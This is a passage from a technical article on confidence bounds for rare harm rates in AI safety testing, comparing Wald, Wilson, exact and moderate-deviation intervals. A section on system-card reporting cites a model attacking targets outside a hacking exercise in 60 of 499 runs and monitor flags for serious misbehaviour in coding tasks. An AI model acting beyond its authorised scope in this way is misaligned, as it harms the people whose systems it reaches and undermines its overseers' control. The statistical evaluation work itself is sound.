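The actual error can be far smaller than the theorem's limit. At λ = 1, a bound computed with the true variance would be S + 1.645 on the scale of expected counts. It would always exceed 1, so its coverage would be 100%, five points above the nominal 95%, whereas the theorem allows an error of 47 points. Most of the Wald bound's undercoverage at small λ therefore comes from estimating the variance from p̂.

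The theorem is also awkward to use, because the limit depends on np and the developer does not know p. Bai and Lam point out that estimating np from the failure count S is circular. Inferring from 30 failures that np is about 30, or from one failure that it is about 1, already assumes that S is probably close to np, which is the kind of claim the normal approximation was supposed to justify.

Computing an exact lower bound on λ from the observed failures avoids this circularity. After 30 failures, the exact 95% lower bound is 21.6, which limits the Berry–Esseen error to about 10 percentage points. After one failure, the lower bound is 0.05, which is too small for the theorem to give any guarantee. But a developer who has software for the exact lower bound can also use it to compute the exact upper bound, and then doesn't need the approximation.

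Another option is to keep testing until a set number of failures, say 30, occur, so that the count is never small. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, this takes about 300,000 trials on average, and testing would continue indefinitely if the model never failed. The number of trials also becomes random, so the exact interval needs a different formula.

### The Wilson interval

Although the developer does not know the true variance, each candidate value of p implies one, namely p(1 − p)/n. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, uses this variance to test each candidate. A candidate above the observed rate stays in the interval if p̂ is no more than z standard deviations below it:

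(p − p̂) / √(p(1 − p)/n) ≤ z

The upper bound is the largest p that passes. Setting the two sides equal and squaring gives n(p − p̂)² = z²p(1 − p), which rearranges to a quadratic equation in p:

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² = 0

The larger solution is the Wilson upper bound:

U = [p̂ + z²/(2n) + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With no failures, this reduces to z²/(n + z²). For a one-sided 95% bound, z² is 2.71, so the bound is about 2.71/n. The developer with 10,000 clean trials would report an upper bound of 2.7 in 10,000.

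That is a sensible number, but it is lower than the exact bound of 3.00/n, so coverage can fall below the nominal 95%. If λ is just above 2.71, a test with no failures gives a Wilson bound that is too low. Such a test has probability e^(−2.71), or 6.7%, so the coverage is 93.3%. This is the worst case for small rates. Coverage drops again as λ rises past the points where the bounds from one, two and three failures become too low, but only to between 93.8% and 94.1%.

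| Expected count λ | Counts for which the Wald bound is too low | Wald coverage | Wilson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | 80.1% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 0 to 2 | 87.5% | 96.0% |
| 10 | 0 to 5 | 93.3% | 97.1% |
| 20 | 0 to 13 | 93.4% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 0 to 84 | 94.2% | 95.4% |

A shortfall of 1.7 points is tolerable for many purposes. A developer who has promised a regulator 95% confidence may find it unacceptable, and should then use the exact bound.

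At stricter error levels the Wilson bound errs in the other direction. With no failures and 99% confidence it is 5.4/n, while the exact bound is 4.6/n. At 99.9% the two are 9.5/n and 6.9/n. A developer who splits a 5% error level evenly over ten kinds of harm, at 0.5% each, would get 6.6/n from Wilson's formula and 5.3/n from the exact one. At these levels the normal curve overstates the probability of seeing no failures. Zero failures lie √λ standard deviations below the expected count λ, and the normal probability of falling that far short shrinks roughly like e^(−λ/2) as λ grows, much more slowly than the true probability, e^(−λ). Wilson's interval therefore includes high harm rates that the data rule out, which makes its upper bound safe but looser than necessary.

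### What simulations and coverage tables add

Bowyer and colleagues tested several two-sided intervals, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, on simulated benchmarks with independent questions. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with smaller datasets. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both had coverage close to their nominal levels. The exact interval contained the true rate more often than its nominal level and was wider than necessary.

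The 92.5% is an average over mostly moderate rates. For a true rate of 1% and 100 questions, λ is 1 and the Wald interval's coverage is about 63%. The additional checks do not test rates this low, since their most extreme fixed rate is 95% correct answers, or a 5% failure rate. The simulation supports the advice to drop the Wald interval for small benchmarks, but it understates the interval's undercoverage for rare harms.

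In *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, McGrath and Burke (2023) calculate coverage for rates from 1 in 10 down to 1 in a million. They argue that the margin of error, half the width of the interval, only makes sense relative to the rate p. A margin of 5 percentage points may be acceptable when p is 10% but is useless when p is 0.1%.

Choosing a sample size to get a fixed margin of error can produce intervals that usually miss the true rate when that rate is low. About 600 trials give a margin of 4 percentage points for a rate near one half. McGrath and Burke find that at that sample size, the 95% Wald interval covers a rate of 1 in 10 about 94.5% of the time, but covers a rate of 1 in 1,000 only 45.2% of the time and a rate of 1 in a million 0.1% of the time.

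They recommend a relative margin between 0.1 and 0.5. For a relative margin r, the Wald formula requires n = z²(1 − p)/(r²p) trials, and multiplying by p shows what this means for small rates:

λ ≈ z²/r²

For a two-sided 95% interval, the recommendation therefore means an expected count λ between about 15 and 384. In their tables, the Wald interval with a relative margin of 0.5 has 93.3% coverage at every rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, because λ is the same at each rate. With a margin of 0.75, where λ is about 7, coverage is 90.4%.

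McGrath and Burke argue that once a study meets this standard, the Wald, Wilson and exact intervals perform much alike, and the usual criticisms of the Wald interval are less serious. The Wilson interval still needed the least data. To keep coverage within two percentage points of 95% and the relative margin at or below 0.75, it needed an expected count of about 7.5, compared with 17 for the exact interval and 28 for the Wald interval. In their example of a COVID-19 vaccine trial, there were 8 cases among 21,720 vaccinated people. If the true rate equalled the observed one, the Wald interval would cover it 89.2% of the time, the Wilson interval 95.2% and the exact interval 96.9%.

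Their defence of the Wald interval is weaker for a developer who needs an upper bound. Two-sided coverage counts errors in both directions, and the Wald interval's errors are mostly in the dangerous direction, where the whole interval is below the true rate. At a relative margin of 0.5, its upper limit is below the true rate nearly 6% of the time, compared with the 2.5% that a two-sided 95% interval should allow. Its lower limit is above the true rate less than 1% of the time.

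The standard may also require more trials than the developer needs. Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within half its value takes about 150,000 trials. If the developer only needs to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an exact bound from 10,000 trials without a failure is enough, though the rate itself remains almost unknown.

### Where normal intervals are a good choice

The normal approximation is useful because one formula works for almost any average, including averages of 1-to-5 scores and of yes-or-no failures. It is also accurate at large counts. With 100 failures in 10,000 trials, the Wald formula gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.16%, and the exact formula gives 1.18%.

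The normal interval also extends easily to more complicated tests. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), an early guide to error bars for language-model evaluations, recommended normal intervals partly because a corrected standard error can account for groups of related questions. To compare two models on the same prompts, the developer subtracts one model's result from the other's on each prompt and computes a normal interval for the average difference, so prompts on which both models fail cancel out.

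Suppose model A fails on 120 of 10,000 prompts, model B fails on 80 of the same prompts, and both fail on 60. The difference is 0.40 percentage points. If the developer ignores the pairing, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.12 to 0.68 points. Accounting for the pairing narrows it to 0.22 to 0.58 points, because only the 80 prompts on which the models differ contribute to the standard error. If the models differed on only three or four prompts, the paired interval would have the same faults as the Wald interval for a single rate. Bowyer and colleagues found that paired normal intervals also contain the true difference too rarely on small datasets, and that a Bayesian method did better. However, their method takes more computation and needs a statistical model of how the two sets of results are related.

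These advantages hardly matter for a single harm rate with independent trials. Standard software can compute the Wilson and exact bounds with one line of code each, and both remain reliable when failures are few.

### How OpenAI reports rates near zero

Current safety reports contain many rates near zero, and readers often cannot tell how uncertain they are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, gives 95% confidence intervals for refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, but does not explain in that section how OpenAI calculated them. The method matters because the Wald formula would give an interval of zero width for a model that refused every attack.

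Other results have no interval. OpenAI reports that Astra took destructive actions in 0.0% of cases and weakened security in 0.0% during simulated office work, but does not give the number of trials. Zero failures in 100 trials would be consistent with a true rate of 3%, and zero in 10,000 with a rate of 0.03%. In the same table, the rate of service disruptions is 0.0% for the model alone and 0.3% when it also had a policy telling it when to ask the user for approval. Without the counts, nobody outside the company can tell whether the policy made things worse or the difference came from a single trial.

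In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reports a rate of 0% on a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope on difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI cautions in the system card that a zero rate on such a test does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use. This warning concerns the narrow range of situations tested. A confidence interval would also show the uncertainty from the limited number of trials.

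Where the card gives counts, readers can calculate a bound themselves. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour. If the tasks are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the expected number of flags is 43.6 with the Wald method, 45.0 with Wilson's and 45.3 with the exact method, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

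The choice of formula matters more for a result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model for OpenAI. In simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. For the second result, the one-sided upper bound on the rate is 0.86% by the Wald formula, 1.20% by Wilson's and 1.25% by the exact calculation. The two-sided Wald interval starts at −0.15%.

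## What moderate deviations theory says about tail probabilities

An upper bound on the harm rate depends on the left-tail probability P(S ≤ k), the chance that a model with a given harm rate would produce k or fewer failures, where k is the number observed. Moderate deviations theory describes how the normal approximation to this probability gets worse as k falls further below the expected count, and provides a correction.

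### Three scales of error

Suppose first that p stays fixed while the number of trials, n, grows. The probability that the observed rate p̂ falls short of p by a given amount depends on how that amount scales with n.

| Regime | Size of the shortfall p − p̂ | Its probability as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | Of order 1/√n | Settles at a constant |
| Moderate deviations | Larger than 1/√n, but still shrinking to zero | Falls to zero, more slowly than exponentially in n |
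| Large deviations | Fixed | Falls exponentially in n |

With a harm rate of 1% and 10,000 trials, p̂ falls below the true rate by 0.16 percentage points or more about 5% of the time. With a million trials, the shortfall with the same probability is 0.016 points. The central limit theorem covers shortfalls like these, which shrink in proportion to 1/√n. A shortfall of half a percentage point is a large deviation because its size stays fixed as n grows, and it is far less likely with a million trials than with 10,000.

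Ganguly and Sutter describe all three regimes with one scaling. They consider shortfalls of size u√(bₙ/n), where the sequence bₙ is called the speed. A constant bₙ gives the scale of the central limit theorem, and bₙ = n gives the scale of large deviations. For moderate deviations, bₙ grows without limit but more slowly than n. If bₙ = √n, for example, the shortfalls shrink like n^(−1/4).

The regimes also correspond to choices of the error level α. If a developer keeps α at 5% for tests of every size, the relevant deviations are on the central limit theorem's scale. If α is 1/n, so that larger tests give stricter guarantees, the developer needs moderate deviations theory. If α halves with every thousand extra trials, the problem is one of large deviations.

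### The rate functions

For a fixed shortfall, the probability that p̂ is at most some q below p shrinks roughly like e^(−n·I(q)), where

I(q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the large-deviation rate function for yes-or-no trials, also known as the relative entropy of q with respect to p. It is zero at q = p and rises as q moves away from p.

In the moderate regime, the probability of a shortfall of u√(bₙ/n) shrinks roughly like e^(−bₙ·J(u)), with the simpler rate function

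J(u) = u² / (2p(1 − p))

Near p, the curve I(q) looks like a parabola, and its second derivative at p is 1/(p(1 − p)), the reciprocal of the variance of a single trial. Giuliano and Macci (2023) note in *Some examples of noncentral moderate deviations for sequences of real random variables* that this link between curvature and variance is typical of moderate deviations. A moderate shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows, so only the parabola matters in the limit.

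For shortfalls of realistic size, the parabola can approximate the relative entropy poorly. With p = 1%, n = 10,000 and an observed rate of 0.5%, there are 50 failures where 100 were expected. The relative entropy gives an exponent of 15.5 and the parabola gives 12.6, so the parabola's estimate of the tail probability, e^(−12.6), is about 17 times as large as the relative entropy's, e^(−15.5).

A test with no failures (q = 0) is the extreme case. Here I(0) = −ln(1 − p), so e^(−n·I(0)) equals (1 − p)ⁿ, the exact probability of seeing no failures. The parabola gives an exponent of only about λ/2, because a shortfall equal to p isn't a moderate deviation, however small p is. This same exponent loosens the Wilson bound at strict error levels.

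### The exponent and the ratio

Two different kinds of result go by the name "moderate deviations", and they promise a developer very different things. The *moderate deviation principle* concerns only the exponent:

(1/bₙ) · ln P(p̂ − p ≤ −u√(bₙ/n)) → −u² / (2p(1 − p))

Dividing the log-probability by bₙ removes every factor that grows or shrinks more slowly than an exponential in bₙ, so the principle gives the same limit for a probability and for one ten times as large. For the normal distribution, e^(−x²/2) is 0.26 at x = 1.645 standard deviations, while the tail probability is 0.05. At x = 3.89, they are 0.00052 and 0.00005. The exponential accuracy that Ganguly and Sutter prove for their intervals is also of this kind, with an unspecified constant in front of the exponential.

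The other result gives the ratio of the true tail to the normal tail. Harald Cramér, a Swedish mathematician who worked on insurance risk, wanted to know how much error came from treating a sum of many claims as normal. His 1938 answer, translated into English as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (2018), applies to any sum of independent, identically distributed terms whose extreme values are rare enough. Trials that can only be 0 or 1 always meet this condition on extreme values.

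Let x be the distance from the expected count in standard deviations, and let γ be the skewness of the failure count, which measures how lopsided its distribution is:

γ = (1 − 2p) / √(np(1 − p))

To a first approximation, Cramér's theorem then says

- left tail: P(S ≤ np − x√(np(1 − p))) ≈ Φ(−x) · exp(−γx³/6)
- right tail: P(S ≥ np + x√(np(1 − p))) ≈ Φ(−x) · exp(+γx³/6)

where Φ(−x) is the normal probability of falling at least x standard deviations below the mean. The exponential factor is the Cramér correction. *Skewness correction in tail probability approximations for sums of local statistics* (2019) uses the name "skewness correction" for it. When p is below one half, γ is positive, so the normal curve overstates the left tail and understates the right one.

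The full correction contains further powers of x. *Refined Cramér-type moderate deviations by Stein's method under dependence* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives the modern statement, in which an error factor of the form 1 + O((1 + x)/√n) remains even when all of these powers are included. Cramér's version had an extra ln n in this error.

The proof relies on a trick called exponential tilting. Let q = k/n be the observed rate, and imagine a second model whose true harm rate is q. For that model, k failures would be an entirely ordinary result. Each outcome's probability under p equals its probability under q times a known factor, and adding these up gives an exact identity:

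P(S ≤ k) = e^(−n·I(q)) · Σ P_q(S = j) · R^(−(k − j)), summed over j from 0 to k

Here P_q is the probability under the second model and R = p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)), which is greater than 1. The first factor now accounts for the event's rarity and needs no approximation. The sum involves only counts near the centre of the second model's distribution, where the central limit theorem gives a good approximation.

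In the example of 50 failures where 100 were expected, the first factor is 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the sum is 0.11, so the probability is 2.1 × 10⁻⁸. The normal curve gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is twelve times too high. Multiplying this estimate by exp(−γx³/6), with x about 5 and γ about 0.1, gives 3.1 × 10⁻⁸, about one and a half times the true value.

The identity also explains where the correction comes from. Written in terms of x, the exponent n·I(q) on the left side is

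x²/2 + γx³/6 + further terms

The two results hold over different ranges because the moderate deviation principle keeps only the x²/2 term, while Cramér's theorem also keeps the remaining terms. For fixed p, the moderate deviation principle requires only that the cubic term be small compared with x²/2, which is true when x is much smaller than √n. For the ratio of the true tail to the normal tail to be close to 1, the cubic term must itself be close to zero, which requires x to be much smaller than n^(1/6). Cramér shows that beyond this range, if the skewness is not zero, the ratio tends to zero in one tail and to infinity in the other.

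The ratio result implies the principle, and *Cramér moderate deviations for a supercritical Galton-Watson process* (Doukhan, Fan and Gao, 2021) derives the principle from it. The principle does not imply the ratio result, because the exponent alone does not determine the ratio.

### Small error levels need relative accuracy

A developer who spreads a total error probability of 5% evenly over 1,000 kinds of harm has α = 5 × 10⁻⁵ for each. The Berry–Esseen theorem is too weak to be useful at that level. Even with 10,000 expected failures, its bound on the absolute error of the normal approximation is about 0.0047, which is a small fraction of a tail probability of 0.05 but 95 times α. The true probability of error could therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly half a percent. Lowering the bound to α itself would take about 90 million expected failures.

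If the normal approximation to the tail probability has a relative error of at most 10%, a nominal α of 5 × 10⁻⁵ means a true error probability between about 4.5 and 5.5 in 100,000.

Cramér had the same complaint about Lyapunov's absolute bound, the one available to him. It guaranteed a ratio close to 1 only for x up to about half of √(ln n), and he called this insufficient because √(ln n) grows so slowly. Fan and Shao (2021), in *Self-normalized Cramér moderate deviations for a supercritical Galton-Watson process*, give modern versions of both guarantees for a model of population growth in which they estimate the average number of offspring. Their interval based on a Berry–Esseen bound requires |ln α| to be small compared with ln n, which excludes α = 1/n. With a finite third moment, their interval based on Cramér's ratio allows any |ln α| that is small compared with n^(1/3), so α may shrink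 faster than any power of 1/n.

Beyond that range, the normal quantile is no longer justified. *Uniform Cramér moderate deviations and Berry-Esseen bounds for a supercritical branching process* (Fan, Hu and Liu, 2020) replaces it with √(2|ln(α/2)|), which depends only on the exponent. For a two-sided α of 5 × 10⁻⁵, this widens the interval from 4.06 to 4.60 standard deviations on each side.

### Rare harms: the expected count replaces n

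All these ranges assume that p stays fixed as n grows, which poorly describes a search for rare harms. The constants hidden in the O(…) terms depend on p and can become very large as p shrinks.

For small p, the skewness γ is close to 1/√λ. The first correction therefore has the exponent

x³ / (6√λ)

and n has dropped out. The plain normal tail is reliable only when x is well below λ^(1/6).

This substitution of λ for n needs a theorem whose constants do not depend on p. Doukhan and colleagues quote one as a lemma. It applies to sums of terms whose higher moments are limited by a number ε, and for yes-or-no trials ε can be 1/√(np(1 − p)), roughly 1/√λ. If np(1 − p) is at least 4 and x is at most a fixed fraction of √λ, the lemma gives

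|ln(true tail / normal tail)| ≤ C · (x³ + (1 + x) ln λ) / √λ

for both tails, with the same C for every n and p. (The lemma also holds for martingales, a class of sums whose terms may depend on earlier ones.) The value of C is unspecified, so the lemma justifies the scaling without giving the developer a usable error bar.

The first correction is shown below for three expected counts and two error levels. The quantile x is 1.645 for α = 0.05 and 3.891 for α = 5 × 10⁻⁵.

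| Expected count λ | Error level α | x³/(6√λ) | Factor for the left tail | Factor for the right tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.235 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.074 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.007 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.10 | 0.045 | 22 |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.98 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.098 | 0.91 | 1.10 |

The correction is accurate at λ = 100. A count at least 1.645 standard deviations below 100 means 83 failures or fewer, and the corrected normal tail and the Poisson distribution both give this a probability of 4.6%. A count at least 3.891 standard deviations below 100 means 61 failures or fewer. The corrected tail gives this a probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, close to the Poisson value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, while the uncorrected normal tail gives 5 × 10⁻⁵.

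At λ = 10 and the stricter error level, the table's numbers mean very little. A count 3.891 standard deviations below the mean would be −2.3, but the lowest possible count is zero, which is only 3.16 standard deviations below. A count of zero has probability e⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, while the normal curve gives 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ for a result at least that low. In the right tail, the true probability is about six times the normal one, while the correction predicts 22 times.

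Liu and colleagues extend the range further with a fourth-order term, which for rare failures multiplies both tails by about exp(−x⁴/(12λ)). For a fixed distribution, they show that the normal tail alone is accurate up to x of order n^(1/6), the skewness correction extends this to n^(1/4), and the fourth-order term extends it to n^(3/10). Each additional term raises the exponent by less, and the exponent approaches 1/2 without reaching it.

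Adding correction terms doesn't always make the approximation more accurate at a given λ, because the extra terms don't reduce the error of order (1 + x)/√λ. At λ = 100 and x = 3.891, the true tail probability is 0.36 times the normal one. The skewness correction alone gives a ratio of 0.37, and adding the fourth-order term changes it to 0.31.

Liu and colleagues also prove a fourth-order result with explicit error terms for sums of dependent variables, but it is poorly suited to rare harms. The error depends on the number of terms in the sum and the maximum size of any one term. With 10,000 independent trials and a harm rate of 1%, the leading part of the error is ten times an unspecified constant. The bound allows for a large contribution from every trial, but nearly all trials in a red-team test contribute almost nothing.

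Moderate deviations theory extends the normal approximation to smaller error levels, but only if λ, the expected number of failures, is large. To keep x³/(6√λ) at or below 0.1, the developer needs about 55 expected failures at α = 0.05 and about 9,600 at α = 5 × 10⁻⁵. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, 9,600 expected failures require 96 million trials.

### When the expected count stays small

If n grows while λ stays at 1 or 3, the failure count never becomes normal. Its limit is the Poisson distribution. Corrections in powers of x/√λ no longer help much, because x/√λ isn't small. For a clean test it equals 1 at every λ. The exponent for zero failures then comes out as

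λ · (1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/20 + …)

The series sums to 1, which gives the correct e^(−λ), but it converges slowly. At λ = 3 the true value is 5%, while stopping after one term gives 22%, after two terms 13.5%, and after three terms 10.5%.

Moderate deviations can also start from a non-normal limit. Giuliano and Macci work through examples, including the smallest of n independent, non-negative measurements. For this minimum, the rate function is a straight line instead of a parabola. The example applies to red-teaming if each response has a safety margin and counts as a failure when the margin falls below some threshold. A test is then clean when the smallest margin is above the threshold. The straight line corresponds to the exponent λ, where the parabola gave λ/2.

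For counts above zero, the natural reference is the Poisson tail. Chen, Fang and Shao (2012), in *Moderate deviations in Poisson approximation*, consider independent trials whose failure probabilities may differ, with p̃ the largest of them and λ their sum. Let Y be a Poisson variable with mean λ, and let ξ = (k − λ)/√λ. For k at or above λ, they prove that

|P(S ≥ k)/P(Y ≥ k) − 1| ≤ C · p̃ · (1 + ξ²)

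as long as p̃(1 + ξ²) stays below a certain constant. The expected count can be 1 or 1,000, because the bound needs only p̃ to be small. When all trials have the same rate, no result of this form can cover a wider range of ξ.

The constants in this theorem are again unspecified. Liu and Xia (2019), in *On moderate deviations in Poisson approximation*, remove that obstacle. For trials with a common harm rate p, λ of at least 1 and x = (k − λ)/√λ of at least 1, their result becomes

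0 > P(S ≥ k)/P(Y ≥ k) − 1 > −2Mp · (x² + 1 + 4x√((1 − e^(−λ))/λ))

with M about 7.4 for small p. The true right tail is therefore always a little lighter than the Poisson tail, by an amount that anyone can calculate.

Suppose the developer suspects a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and wants to know how likely 10,000 trials are to produce many more failures than the one expected. The normal column below gives the tail probability starting from k − 1/2 rather than k, the usual correction for whole-number counts.

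| Failures, at least | Poisson tail | Normal tail | Liu and Xia's limit on the Poisson tail's relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37% | 0.023% | 4.4% |
| 8 | 0.0010% | 0.000000004% | 10.7% |

The normal tail is too low by a factor of 16 in the first row and about 250,000 in the second. The exact binomial probability of at least five failures differs from the Poisson tail by only 0.06%, much less than the guaranteed error bound.

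Absolute error bounds have the same problem with the Poisson approximation as with the normal one. A standard bound, which Chen and colleagues also derive, limits the difference between the binomial and Poisson probabilities in this example to 0.0063 percentage points. That is adequate for the tail probability at five failures, but it is six times the tail probability at eight. Liu and Xia say they study ratios because the usual error estimates for counts of rare events are often larger than the probability of interest.

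Their first illustration concerns records, observations that exceed all earlier ones. In 100,000 random draws, the expected number of records after the first draw is only about 11, because later draws rarely set one. At three standard deviations above the mean, the ratio of the true tail probability to the normal one was still far from 1 at that sample size, with or without the half-unit adjustment, and the Poisson approximation was more accurate.

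The condition that every trial has a small failure probability matters when a developer uses a fixed list of prompts. If the rates differ, Liu and Xia's bound depends on the sum of the squared rates divided by the sum of the rates, which gives the most vulnerable prompts the most weight. Suppose ten prompts in a list of 10,000 each have a prompt-level rate θ of 10% and the others never fail. If the developer sends each prompt once, the expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of five or more is 0.16% instead of the Poisson value of 0.37%. If the developer instead draws every prompt at random from a large pool, each trial has the same average rate, so this problem does not arise.

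The Poisson distribution overstates tail probabilities for common harms because its variance is np, while the binomial variance is np(1 − p). Liu and Xia show that this bias remains however large n becomes. At 3.891 standard deviations, the Poisson tail probability is more than twice the true one with p = 10% and 8% too high with p = 1%. The bias is negligible at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. Liu and Xia remove it by matching the variance as well as the mean.

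Both Poisson papers treat the right tail, while an upper bound on the harm rate needs the left one. For independent trials with a common rate, simple algebra fills the gap. When p is small and k is at or below λ, the ratio of the binomial to the Poisson probability of exactly k failures is close to

exp(p · (k − (k − λ)²) / (2λ))

When a test finds no failures, the binomial probability is about e^(−pλ/2) times the Poisson probability. With 10,000 trials and λ = 10, the Poisson probability is only about 0.5% higher than the binomial probability. For 50 or fewer failures when 100 were expected, at a harm rate of 1%, the Poisson tail is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ and the binomial tail is 2.1 × 10⁻⁸. The Poisson value is too high in both cases, so a developer who uses it gets a slightly looser but still safe bound.

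Software can compute the binomial tail directly, so a developer with independent trials doesn't need any of these approximations. The Poisson theorems are more useful when no exact formula exists. Chen and colleagues extend theirs to trials that each depend on a limited number of others, but the error bound then includes a term for how often related trials fail together. If failures tend to cluster, that term is large and the Poisson tail may be far from the true one.

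## Turning moderate deviations into an upper bound, step by step

*Inversion* turns a tail approximation into an upper bound. For each candidate harm rate p, the developer calculates the probability that a model with that rate would produce S or fewer failures, and keeps p if that probability is at least α. The largest p kept is the upper bound U.

Suppose a test of 250,000 independent trials produces 25 failures, an observed rate of 1 in 10,000, and α is again 5 × 10⁻⁵, the level for 1,000 kinds of harm. If the true rate were 1.5 in 10,000, the test would produce 25 or fewer failures 2.0% of the time. That is above α, so the developer can't rule out that rate. If the true rate were 2.5 in 10,000, the probability would be about 6 in 100 million, which is below α, so the developer rules it out. The upper bound lies between these two rates.

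U is below the true rate only if the developer has discarded the true rate, which happens only when the failure count lands in a tail whose probability is below α. If an approximation understates the tail probability, U falls below the true rate too often. Overstating it keeps the bound safe but makes U higher than necessary.

### Ganguly and Sutter's interval

Ganguly and Sutter begin by choosing how fast the probability of error should fall as the sample grows. Their target is e^(−r·b), where r is a fixed positive number and b is the speed. They then keep every parameter value for which the moderate-deviation rate function, evaluated at the scaled gap between that value and the estimate, is at most r. For a harm rate the condition is

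n(p − p̂)² / (2b · p(1 − p)) ≤ r

If the developer sets e^(−r·b) equal to α, then 2rb = 2 ln(1/α), and the condition becomes

n(p − p̂)² ≤ 2 ln(1/α) · p(1 − p)

This is the inequality behind the Wilson interval, with z = √(2 ln(1/α)) in place of the normal quantile. The formula that Ganguly and Sutter give for yes-or-no data confirms it. With η = 2rb/n, their upper endpoint is

U = [2p̂ + η + √(η² + 4ηp̂(1 − p̂))] / (2(1 + η))

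and putting z²/n in place of η turns it into Wilson's upper bound. For small rates, the calculation has three steps:

1. Compute z² = 2 ln(1/α). For α = 5 × 10⁻⁵ this is 19.81.
2. Compute the bound on the expected count, λ = S + z²/2 + √(z²S + z⁴/4). With 25 failures, this is 25 + 9.90 + √(495.2 + 98.1), or 59.3.
3. Divide by n. The bound on the harm rate is 2.37 in 10,000.

For a single test, only the product rb matters. Ganguly and Sutter describe b as a design choice, where a larger b gives a stronger guarantee but a wider interval. In their simulations of diffusions, they used b = n^(5/11) and r = 0.01, where n is the length of the observed path. The same settings would give a nominal error level of 52% for 10,000 trials and 5.8% for 250,000. A developer should choose α first and calculate rb from it.

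The bound is wide because e^(−x²/2) overstates the normal tail probability. At α = 5 × 10⁻⁵, Ganguly and Sutter's z is 4.45 and the normal quantile is 3.89. At α = 0.05, they are 2.45 and 1.645, so even with a very large expected count the bound would be too low only about 0.7% of the time, not 5%. The ratio of z to the normal quantile slowly approaches 1 as α shrinks. After a clean test, the bound is about 2 ln(1/α)/n (6.0/n for α = 0.05), which is twice the exact bound at every small error level.

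Ganguly and Sutter prove that their interval is optimal by five criteria:

- The probability of missing the true value falls at least as fast as e^(−r·b), apart from factors that grow more slowly than an exponential in b.
- No other interval with this accuracy is eventually smaller.
- Both ends of the interval converge to the true value as the sample grows.
- The probability of leaving out a wrong value does not become exponentially small.
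- In large samples, no other interval with this accuracy is less likely to contain a given wrong value.

The criterion about size is weaker than it sounds. Ganguly and Sutter compare the endpoints of two intervals after multiplying both by a factor that grows more slowly than √(n/b). The interval's width is of order √(b/n), so the scaled width still shrinks to zero, and an interval twice as wide would pass the same comparison. The last criterion has a similar weakness, since any interval that converges to the true value eventually excludes every fixed wrong value. An interval can therefore be optimal in this sense and still give an upper bound twice as high as necessary.

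The guarantee on the error probability is also a limit, for each fixed p as n grows. It doesn't directly cover a test with 25 failures, or a series of ever larger tests for ever rarer harms. For upper bounds on a harm rate, a short argument fills the gap. In the exponential-tilting identity, P(S ≤ k) equals e^(−n·I(q)) times a sum that cannot exceed 1, where q = k/n and I(q) is the relative entropy. When p is at most one half, the relative entropy at any q below p is at least as large as the parabola (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)). Together these give

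P(S ≤ k) ≤ e^(−n(p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)))

so the developer discards the true rate with probability at most α, whatever the sample size. The bound of 59.3 is loose but safe.

The same argument works with the relative entropy in place of the parabola. Solving e^(−n·I(q)) = α lowers the bound from 59.3 to 54.3, and for a clean test it gives the exact bound. Shekhar and Ramdas (2026), in *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions*, study the corresponding problem for samples drawn without replacement from a finite pool, as when a developer tests part of a stored set of conversations. They prove that a rate function sets a minimum width for any interval with guaranteed coverage, and they construct an interval whose width is within constant factors of that minimum. Their result requires extremely small error levels. For yes-or-no outcomes and a pool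 of a million conversations, the minimum is uninformative unless α is below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. They consider the interval they constructed to be of limited direct use and develop others for practice.

Ganguly and Sutter's method applies more widely than a Wilson interval. It works for any estimator that satisfies a moderate deviation principle with a suitable rate function, including estimators from dependent data. They work out intervals for independent data from seven standard distributions and for two diffusions, which are processes that move continuously under random noise. They cite moderate deviation results for Markov chains, in which each state depends on the one before, but don't work out an interval for one.

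Another version of the bound covers independent data with an unknown distribution over a bounded range. A developer whose judge scores harm from 0 to 1 could use it to bound the average score. The calculation minimises an expression over one variable, using only the observed scores and the highest possible score. If every score is zero, this version gives the same bound as the yes-or-no formula.

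### The Cramér-corrected bound

Another way to tighten the bound is to use the normal tail probability with its skewness correction. For small harm rates, the developer solves

Φ(−x) · exp(−x³/(6√λ)) = α, where x = (λ − S − ½)/√λ

The half is the usual correction for whole-number counts, so "25 or fewer" covers everything up to 25.5.

1. Pick a trial value of λ above S + ½ and compute x.
2. Multiply the normal tail probability at x by the skewness factor.
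3. If the product is above α, raise λ. If it is below α, lower it.
4. When the product equals α, divide λ by n.

The left side of the equation falls steadily as λ rises, so there is only one solution and repeated halving of the search range will find it. For 25 failures and α = 5 × 10⁻⁵, the search looks like this:

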